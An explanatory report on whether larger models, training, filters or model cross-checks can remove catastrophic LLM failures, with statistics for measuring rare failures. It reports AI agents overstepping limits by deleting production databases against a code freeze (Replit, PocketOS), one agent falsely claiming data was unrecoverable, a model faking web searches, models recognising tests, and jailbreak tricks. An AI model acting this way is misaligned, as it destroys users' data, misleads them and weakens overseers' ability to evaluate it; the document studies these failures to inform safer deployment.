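# Whether larger models, better training, feedback, filters or models checking one another can remove catastrophic failures in large language models

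## What is claimed, and what would count as removing catastrophic failures?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further to follow instructions, so that it can answer questions and write software. An LLM connected to tools can also act, for example by running code or changing a database, and is then called an agent. Most of what LLMs produce is good enough for its purpose, but some of it is wrong, and a small part of what is wrong does severe or irreversible harm. A catastrophic failure is an output or action that does such harm, however rare it is.

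Developers have tried to remove catastrophic failures with larger models, better training, human feedback, filters, and second models that check the first. These remedies can raise the average quality of outputs without necessarily improving the worst ones. Since January 2025, a claim has circulated that none of them improves the worst outputs.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

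$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. $T$ is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a single unusual draw near the start can lead to a quite different answer.

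Because the exponential in the formula is never zero, plain sampling gives every possible text a nonzero probability, including the terrible ones. Operators often discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which sets some probabilities to zero, but they choose those tokens by how likely they are, not by how much harm they would do.

Outputs can still vary at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, whose size changes with the load, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions. The resulting rounding differences can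 change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents five times on each task, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and found that agents that could solve a task still often failed it on another run.

### Mistakes that slip past checks designed for people

The blunt answer began as a reaction to the essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), which starts with the ways people have long guarded against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Such controls work because human mistakes follow patterns. They tend to occur at the edge of what someone knows, they come in clusters, and they increase with tiredness. People who are out of their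 depth will also often admit it.

According to Schneier and Sanders, LLM mistakes don't follow this pattern. They occur at seemingly random times, are spread evenly over topics, and are stated as confidently as correct answers. A model that has just analysed what makes a product profitable may then make an error about what money is. Spot-checking the hard topics or waiting for signs of hesitation is therefore a poor way to find such mistakes. Schneier and Sanders say LLM errors differ from human ones in their "weirdness", and expressly do not argue that they are more frequent or more serious. They think it helps to ask a model the same question in several wordings and combine the answers, and that making it double-check its work helps to some extent.

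Later measurements count against the idea that errors are scattered. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill each one required and looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) found that small open models tend to fail in a few repeated ways within a given kind of task. For the smallest model tested, three automatically learned rules caught about 75% of the invalid TypeScript programs it wrote, but for another model on the same task, the full set of rules caught only 4%. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that LLM errors in maths formed tighter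 clusters than the errors of real people, which is the opposite of what the essay describes.

All of this evidence concerns wrong sums and broken code, not disasters, and much of it comes from older or smaller models. It still matters for the remedies, because people can find and target errors that cluster. The point about confidence also applies less to recent models. Rabanser and colleagues found that these models' stated confidence matches their actual success noticeably better, but on one of the two test sets, confidence scores became no better at separating the tasks an agent had failed from those it had solved.

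### The claim in its sharpest form

Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, summarised the essay, and a reader's comment on the summary goes much further than the essay does. The reader models an LLM as containing a random number generator that occasionally makes it "output the worst possible thing at any given moment". In this model, the LLM also does so whenever the hash of the input ends in a couple of zeroes. A hash is a number that a program computes from a text in such a way that the slightest change to the text gives an unrelated number. Nobody can tell by reading a prompt whether its hash ends in zeroes, but anyone who tries enough variants will soon find one that does.

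The commenter writes that nobody has found a way to improve LLMs enough to replace this model with a better one, whether through larger models, improved training or feedback, filters, outside checks, or groups of LLMs checking other LLMs. Because catastrophic failure "happens often and without warning", the commenter argues, LLMs are safe only for uses that face no attackers and can tolerate failure, and text adventure games are probably the only reliable one.

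This anonymous comment contains no data and cites no experiment. Its one example is a passing mention of "Q* aka strawberry", names that press reports had attached to an OpenAI project on reasoning. It is worth testing because it names specific remedies and suggests how the failures arise.

In that picture, the random number generator stands for random failures, which appear on some runs of an input and not on others. The hash stands for systematic failures, which recur whenever the same input, or the same kind of input, is given. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ leads to a catastrophic failure on one run. With the random number generator, $p(x)$ is small for every input but never zero. With the hash, it is 1 for a small, scattered fraction of inputs. Running the model again and comparing the answers may expose a random failure but not a systematic one, because a systematic failure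 occurs on every run.

Researchers can measure how ordinary errors divide between the two. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually drew at least 30 answers to each question and split a model's error into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varies from run to run (variance):

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The share of error due to variance ranges from zero, when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, to one, when every error is inconsistent. This share rose with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions an agent took, so a model looks more like the random number generator on long agent tasks than on short questions.

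Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that varied answers need not indicate a fault, since the question may be ambiguous or the choice may not matter. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations and sampled each one 20 times. Frontier models took the same position in all 20 samples on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. But a model can be consistently wrong, and a failure that occurs once in ten thousand runs will usually not appear in 20 samples. Neither study counted catastrophes, so applying these proportions to the worst outputs is a guess.

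The hash half also needs correcting, because real triggers are not arbitrary. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Schneier and Sanders point out that many successful jailbreaks resemble the tricks people play on each other, such as insisting that the request is only a joke. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard characters, would fool no human. An attacker who finds one such trigger can look for similar ones instead of searching blindly. A defender can also train or filter against all triggers of that kind, which would be impossible if they were as patternless as a hash.

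### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app by describing what he wanted in plain language to an agent from the company Replit, which wrote the code. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without permission, and by SaaStr's account the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then falsely told Lemkin that the database could not be restored to an earlier version, but he recovered the data.

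Much of the coverage focused on the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" on seeing a database that appeared empty. That explanation is also sampled text, and it may or may not describe what produced the command.

The failure happened in ordinary use, without an attacker, and the customer was asking for the opposite of what happened. It is harder to tell whether the failure was random or systematic, because that would take many reruns of the same session from the same starting point. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports one hint that it was systematic. According to Lemkin, the agent broke another freeze on 20 July, seconds after he had posted that there was no way to enforce one.

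A single incident also can't establish a failure rate, the share of uses in which a stated kind of failure occurs, without the number of comparable sessions that ended well. It does show severity, meaning how much harm a failure does when it happens, and here the harm was limited. The app was a demo, though it held real data, and Lemkin estimated his loss at around 100 hours of work, according to the German technology site heise, in *Artificial intelligence*.

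A similar mistake did far more damage in April 2026. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, with one call to its cloud provider. The call also deleted the backups, which were on the same storage volume. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reported that the newest usable copy was three months old. Some rental firms could not find the records of customers arriving to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The location of the backups explains much of the difference between the two cases. Severity depends partly on the systems around the model, and engineers can reduce it without changing the model. Replit now gives each published app a production database separate from the one used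 in development, which would have prevented the July deletion.

Rabanser and colleagues, who cite the Replit case, build the distinction into their measure of risk:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A violation is a breach of a rule set for the task, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, and its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 20% of tasks, always mildly (0.25), and another in 5%, always severely (1). Multiplying frequency by severity gives both a score of 0.05, but few people would consider them equally safe if a severe violation meant an unrecoverable database. Because the product doesn't show how often severe violations occur, anyone testing a remedy has to report frequency and severity separately. Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average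 can hide the failures of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

In ordinary use, the failure rate is the average of $p(x)$ over the inputs people happen to send. An attacker instead searches for the input with the highest $p(x)$. A remedy can greatly reduce the average without reducing this maximum. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their tests, so their results apply only to ordinary use.

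### Three readings of the claim

The comment's claim can be read in three ways. The phrase "meaningfully improve" suggests that the remedies do nothing worthwhile. The demand that someone replace the random-number model suggests a much higher bar for the remedies, because that model still fits as long as any chance of disaster remains. The conclusion about text adventure games depends on a reading between these two, that the remaining failures are too frequent for serious work. Someone could easily defend the claim in one sense and then draw conclusions that depend on another.

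On the no-effect reading, no remedy lowers the rate of severe failures. This is the strongest version of the claim and the easiest to refute, because it takes only one good comparison showing that, under the same pattern of use, the same kind of severe failure is less frequent with a remedy than without it, by more than chance can explain. The comparison must count severe failures specifically, since a remedy could halve the small errors without reducing the severe ones. It must also include any severe failures that the remedy introduces. A remedy that turns severe failures into mild ones, as a working backup does, counts against this reading.

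Some evidence points against this claim. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In simulated customer service, the newest models committed markedly fewer violations, and severe ones were rare. But those models differ from their predecessors in many ways, so the comparison can't show which change reduced violations. The customer-service test also had only 26 tasks, and an LLM judged the results.

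The not-enough reading is that remedies help, but not enough for high-stakes use. This claim is meaningless until someone names a target. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or nine nines of reliability per hour (the number of 9s in the success rate, so 99.9% is three nines). Commenters on the forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* mention five nines as typical for computer servers, and one considers even two nines extremely hard for anything involving AI. The post itself argues that a technology on which a whole society relies will eventually meet every situation, so a technique that "mostly works" will surely fail.

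To refute this reading, evaluators would have to choose a use and a target rate of severe failures in advance, then show that the actual rate falls below the target, allowing for statistical uncertainty. This would refute the reading for that use only. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten is unacceptable if it works unattended, but Rabanser and colleagues observe that it may still be a useful assistant when a person reviews its output. Coding assistants are widely used this way, and that alone makes the commenter's list of safe uses too short.

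On the no-guarantee reading, remedies may make catastrophic failures arbitrarily rare, but none of them rules such failures out. No number of clean tests can refute this, because the next input may be the one that fails. The forum post calls a perfect track record "necessary yet insufficient". Refuting the claim takes an argument that covers every input, including those an attacker would choose. Kim and colleagues make this requirement exact by demanding that the probability of any bad output be zero for every prompt in a domain. Their learned filters only make bad outputs rarer. Software can guarantee that a model's output fits a formal grammar, but many properties people care about, even whether a program uses its data types correctly, cannot be reduced to a grammar.

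A guarantee covers only a stated kind of harm. An agent that cannot reach the production database cannot delete it, whatever tokens it samples, but the agent can still give ruinous advice. Plain sampling leaves every text with some probability, so making a bad output less likely, by however much, cannot guarantee that it never occurs. A guarantee has to come from something that blocks the output or its effects.

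## How can failures that almost never happen be measured?

The no-effect and not-enough readings both depend on how often severe failures happen. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions that are too small to measure such rates. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers has about a 1% chance of appearing among 1,000 test answers, so a model with this failure will usually get the same score as one without it.

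### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, a tester can reject any value of $p$ that would have made such a streak less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

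Because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, no failures in $n$ runs gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. This is called the rule of three. A tester therefore needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to support a rate below 1 in 100,000, or 99.999% reliability (five nines). If one of those runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 100,000, and the tester needs about 474,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 100,000.

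Measuring a rate takes far more runs than bounding it. The standard error of a measured rate, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Setting this equal to a chosen error $\varepsilon$ gives, for small $p$,

$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works this out for $p = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, which gives $10^{-5}/10^{-12} = 10^7$, or ten million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%.

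Testing whether a remedy reduces rare failures also takes a very large number of runs. Suppose a remedy halves a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. A million runs of each version would give about ten failures without the remedy and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With ten million runs each, the counts would be about 100 and 50, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. A small test that finds no improvement in the rarest failures may simply have had too few runs to detect one.

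Such low rates matter because models are used so often. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query would be expected 1,000 times a day. That might be tolerable if the failure is a wrong sum, but not if it is a deleted database.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the test runs resemble actual use, and repeating a few prompts many times doesn't make them more representative. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts covering 18 categories of risk 100 times each, at temperature zero, on GPT-4o and three open models. Every model failed on more of the prompts than it had with three runs per prompt. But the extra runs added no new prompts, so even if a model had handled all 90 perfectly every time, the rule of three would only show that fewer than about 3 in 90 prompts of this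 kind cause failures.

The count also depends on what the tester calls a failure. Broadwater compared two of the models under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N, per 100,000 runs | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and other failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

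The rates are high because the prompts come from a safety benchmark designed to provoke failures, so multiplying these rates by the volume of ordinary traffic would overestimate the number of failures. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures in the last row are gibberish, so a broad definition of failure can hide differences that matter.

### Counting failures in real use

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has enough traffic to count failures that ordinary test sets miss. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), its researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. A newer model then wrote the next reply, and an LLM graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations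 in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

In real use, the grader classed 63.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as containing harassment and 3.7 as containing disallowed content about self-harm. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 31.0 to 11.4 per 100,000, while the rate for hateful content rose from 11.4 to 39.0. Few of these replies would count as catastrophes, but the figures show that one kind of rare failure can become less common while another becomes more common. A single overall rate could hide both changes.

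Conventional tests predicted the changes poorly. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Results on those prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven of them, barely better than chance, while the simulated conversations did so in 12. One possible reason is that models can often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves better during tests, the tests will underestimate its failure rate.

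The simulation also badly underestimated how often models would do what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of this error to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Across all 20 categories, their GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

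Even this much data cannot rule out failures that are rare enough. To look for new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers audited about 700,000 replies and assumed that they would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, so the lowest rate they could rule out was 2.86 per 100,000. For a known failure that the grader never misses, 700,000 replies without a failure would rule out any rate above 0.43 per 100,000. Not knowing what to look for therefore makes the limit almost seven times higher. At a billion replies a day, a new kind of failure just below the higher limit would happen about 28,000 times a day.

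Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

### Estimating rates too low to count

One way round the cost is to sample from a model that fails more often and then correct for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to query $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the altered model does. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. With $k$ answers from the altered model, the estimate of the original model's failure probability is

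$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}$$

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, sampling the original model directly would take 10,000 runs on average to produce one harmful answer.

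In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the altered model by steering. They record a model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add that difference to the activations while the model runs. Estimates are noisy if the altered model differs too much from the original, so they also blend the two models' token probabilities and switch to the original model partway through an answer. They choose the strength of each adjustment on a tenth of the queries, then use the same settings for all the queries.

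The test used 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, on five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its top-scoring token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and closely matched its rates.

The method also made it practical to test many wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rephrasings of each question, none meant to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but for the worst rephrasing it was 28%. Ten thousand direct samples are too few to confirm the lower estimate, but direct sampling did confirm that the rephrasings with the highest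 estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A test with one wording per topic can evidently miss most of the risk.

Importance sampling can fail if the altered model rarely produces some of the failures that the original produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. The few samples that contain such a failure get very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. More often there will be no such sample, and the estimate will be too low with no sign that it is wrong. This is a serious limitation for accidents, because a model steered towards answering harmful requests won't necessarily become more likely to delete a database by mistake.

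*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch by sampling only from the original model. At intervals, the method uses the model's internal activations to estimate which partial answers are more likely to end in failure, and shifts the remaining runs towards them. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models, and a very accurate judge. If the true failure rate is one in a million, direct sampling with a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will produce 100 false alarms for every real failure, and reweighting does not remove false alarms.

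A probability for each test query still doesn't show how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be. Jones and colleagues estimate this by extrapolation. They take 100 to 1,000 test queries, estimate the failure probability $p(x)$ of each, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p(x))$. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ follows a straight line once $\psi$ is large:

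$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. The worst of $n$ queries should lie near the top $1/n$ of the distribution, so setting $S = 1/n$ gives its predicted score, $-(\ln n + b)/a$. They then convert this score back into a probability. With a 1,000-query test, they can extrapolate the growth in scores from the top 1% to the top 0.1% to predict the top 0.001%, which a deployment of 100,000 queries would reach.

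In tests on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Over all the test sizes, the forecasts for the worst query were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors could still be large, averaging 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues later replaced this stand-in with their own estimates, and a forecast from 30% of their rephrased questions closely predicted the worst risks among the other 70%.

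The extrapolation depends on the deployed model receiving the same kinds of queries as the test. Attackers break this assumption whenever they adapt their queries to the model, and ordinary users can break it by finding new uses for the model. The straight line must also continue well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three powers of ten, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion covers six. A kind of failure that is absent from the ten highest scores does not affect the line, even if it dominates at larger scale.

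Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need no access to a model's internals. They search for severe outputs in stages and keep track of how improbable each stage is. A fixed procedure turns 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the token representations of a small helper model, and a formula scores the severity of the reply. From 1,000 prompts they keep the 100 with the most severe replies. They then vary the numbers behind those prompts to build a new set of 1,000 that all pass the same threshold, and repeat the process. Each stage contributes a factor of 0.1, so with $m$ stages the estimate is

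$$\hat{p} = 0.1^{\,m-1} \times (\text{share of the last set that reaches the target})$$

The target for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The length threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118, with about a tenth of replies passing each one. Of the last set, 33.5% reached the target, so the estimated probability was $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000. The search took 3,700 runs, and direct sampling would have produced about one such reply in that many. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average estimate fell within the direct result's margin of error.

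Eshra and colleagues make clear that these are not rates for real use, because nobody writes prompts in this way. For one model, the estimated rate of overlong replies dropped from 54.5% to 0.93% when they changed the helper model. Overlong replies mostly waste money, so the results are also weak evidence about catastrophes. More fundamentally, the search needs milder outcomes that lead towards the severe one. Reply length varies by degrees, but an agent either deletes a database or doesn't. If failures were as patternless as the hash in the Hackaday comment, near misses would not help to find them.

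### Where failures concentrate

Failures have some pattern, at least in school maths. Kim, Gu and colleagues wrote nine word-problem templates and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested three small models, collecting 4 to 24 answers to each problem and counting a failure only when the most common answer was wrong or tied.

A few inputs caused most of the failures. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a drinks recipe problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the sugar-to-water ratio specified one cup of water, because the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons when the problem didn't ask for it. In a fruit-growing problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when the field measured 35 units, and the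 model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Changing people's names or the kind of drink made little difference.

Kim, Gu and colleagues used this pattern to measure failure rates with fewer problems. They first sampled all versions of a problem equally. Over ten rounds, they shifted the sampling towards the names and numbers that had appeared in failures, while still drawing some problems evenly to avoid missing any region entirely. They then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as in importance sampling from an altered model. In the best case, even sampling would have needed 156 times as many problems to reach the same precision. In most other cases, the reduction ranged from none to about 17-fold, and it was smallest where failures were common or spread out.

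The better measurements revealed differences between models that would score about the same on an ordinary benchmark. On a problem about fish lengths, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time when a vote among 16 answers decided the final one. But per million problems, gpt-oss-20b failed 254 times, Gemini 328 times and Qwen 614 times. Five nines (99.999% reliability) allows ten failures per million, so even the best model failed about 25 times as often as that.

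The models' ranking changed with the task, so each failure rate applies only to a particular model on a particular task. On a problem about dice, Gemini failed 0.34% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 2.6% and Qwen 7.2%.

On several templates, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini never failed, and the stated upper limit is 5.3 failures per million. This limit comes from the rule of three, with 5.3 in place of 3 because the confidence level is stricter. It would meet the five-nines target, but to save computing time, Kim, Gu and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to each problem and drew their million samples from those. A failure that was not among the stored answers could not appear in the sample, however many times they drew.

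Counting failures after a vote can also hide random ones. If a model gets a problem wrong on one run in ten, independently each time, a vote of 16 will almost always correct it. On the drinks recipe, Qwen's failures fell from 2,950 per million with votes of four to 203 with votes of 16, and the remaining failures were more concentrated. The study therefore shows that the failures that remain after repeated runs are systematic, but not that most failures are.

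But the clustering was already clear with votes of four. It fits neither half of the Hackaday comment's model, because a random number generator and a hash would each fail as often on 3/7 as on 2/7. The evidence comes only from small models and school maths, where wrong answers do no harm.

### What the pattern means for remedies

Failures range from random ones, whose probability on any attempt is close to zero, to systematic ones, which happen every time. On one version of the fish problem, Qwen gave three right answers and five wrong ones in eight attempts, so its probability of failure lies between those extremes. The exact probability determines how much repetition can help.

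Suppose an agent takes the wrong irreversible action on one task in 1,000, and its operator allows such an action only when two separate runs both choose it. If every task carries the same 0.001 chance of failure, both runs will fail on one task in a million. If instead the agent always fails on one task in 1,000 and never on the others, both runs will fail on one task in 1,000, as before. In general, the rate after the check is the average of $p(x)^2$, where $p(x)$ is the chance of failure on task $x$. This average can lie anywhere between the square of the original rate and the original rate.

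A test that runs each task once would give the same rate of 1 in 1,000 in both cases. Testers have to repeat individual tasks to find out whether repetition will help, and try many different tasks to find systematic failures.

When failures are systematic, it helps to find the trigger. Once developers know that 2/7 causes failures, they can train the model on problems containing it or send those problems to a calculator. Kim, Gu and colleagues propose using their method to select training examples and safeguards. Random failures have no such trigger, so developers have to compare several runs or catch the bad output afterwards. A second model helps with systematic failures only if it doesn't fail on the same inputs. Measures that limit the damage, such as separate backups, help with both kinds.

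Researchers disagree about whether random or consistent errors dominate. Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of errors grows with longer reasoning. Even on a single question, a model's errors were less consistent when it happened to reason for longer than usual, although its accuracy was about the same. The researchers also found that the random share sometimes rose with model size on hard questions.

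Graham and colleagues dispute what this measure shows. Whenever a model's most common answer is right, the formula counts all of its error as random, however small that error is. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore gets the maximum randomness score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125.

This makes some sense for choosing a remedy, because voting would correct the first model and not the second. But the random share of errors does not measure how often random errors occur. If larger models lose their systematic errors faster than their random ones, the random share rises even while random errors become rarer. Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the original study's data. On the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test, the largest model in each of three families contradicted itself less often than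 the smallest, and less often missed a question that it usually got right. The test was multiple-choice and counted every wrong answer the same, so the result does not show whether the failures of larger models are also less severe.

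## Do larger and more capable models fail less badly?

Developers have improved LLMs largely by making them bigger, with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and by training them on more text with more computing power. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is one of the best-known studies of how this affects reliability, though it is already dated. It compared successive models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, the work of an international group of researchers. The models did sums, solved anagrams, answered questions about places and science, and rearranged information, with tasks of each kind ranging from easy to hard for people.

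The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning that the model declined or dodged the question. Larger models, and models with more training in following instructions, gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, but often gave plausible wrong answers instead. Suppose an early model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 10 wrong, while its successor gets 65 right, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. The successor is more capable, but a user who believes every answer will be misled three times as often.

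People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. The models did better on questions that people find easier, but the researchers found no level of difficulty at which errors disappeared, so a user could not pick out a set of easy tasks and trust the model with them. The paper calls larger models less reliable in this sense. It did not measure how severe the errors were, so a wrong anagram counted as much as any other error.

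The study's newest models were versions of GPT-4, and models have changed a great deal since. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence better predicts whether they succeed, which weakens the study's complaint about plausible wrong answers. Its complaint about errors on easy questions remains more relevant.

### Easy questions still produce some errors

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, to check whether a model that solves one version also solves the others.

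The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants in a question family. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they had the necessary ability but did not always use it.

Some of this fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets four attempts in a row right only $0.97^4 = 88.5\%$ of the time. The differences between models matter more for judging the effect of capability. The gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The most consistent model, at 92.4%, had the smallest gap, so better models improved their worst performance as well as their best.

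These percentages overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. A family of questions could enter the exam only if at least one of five models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got its first question wrong in at least one of four tries. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress on the exam over the preceding six months. But the exam shows that in late 2026 models still lacked the zone of guaranteed success that Zhou and colleagues looked for in 2024. Like their study, it counts errors but doesn't measure the harm they would do.

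### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

An agent's mistakes can do harm directly, so the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues bears more closely on catastrophic failures. It borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers treat reliability as several separate properties. The researchers defined twelve metrics in four groups:

| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
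|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its success an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score for both |
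| Safety | How many tasks an agent completes without breaking a rule, and how severe the violations are when it does break one |

The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers ran each task five times and reworded it in five ways that imitate real users, with typos and abbreviations. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields.

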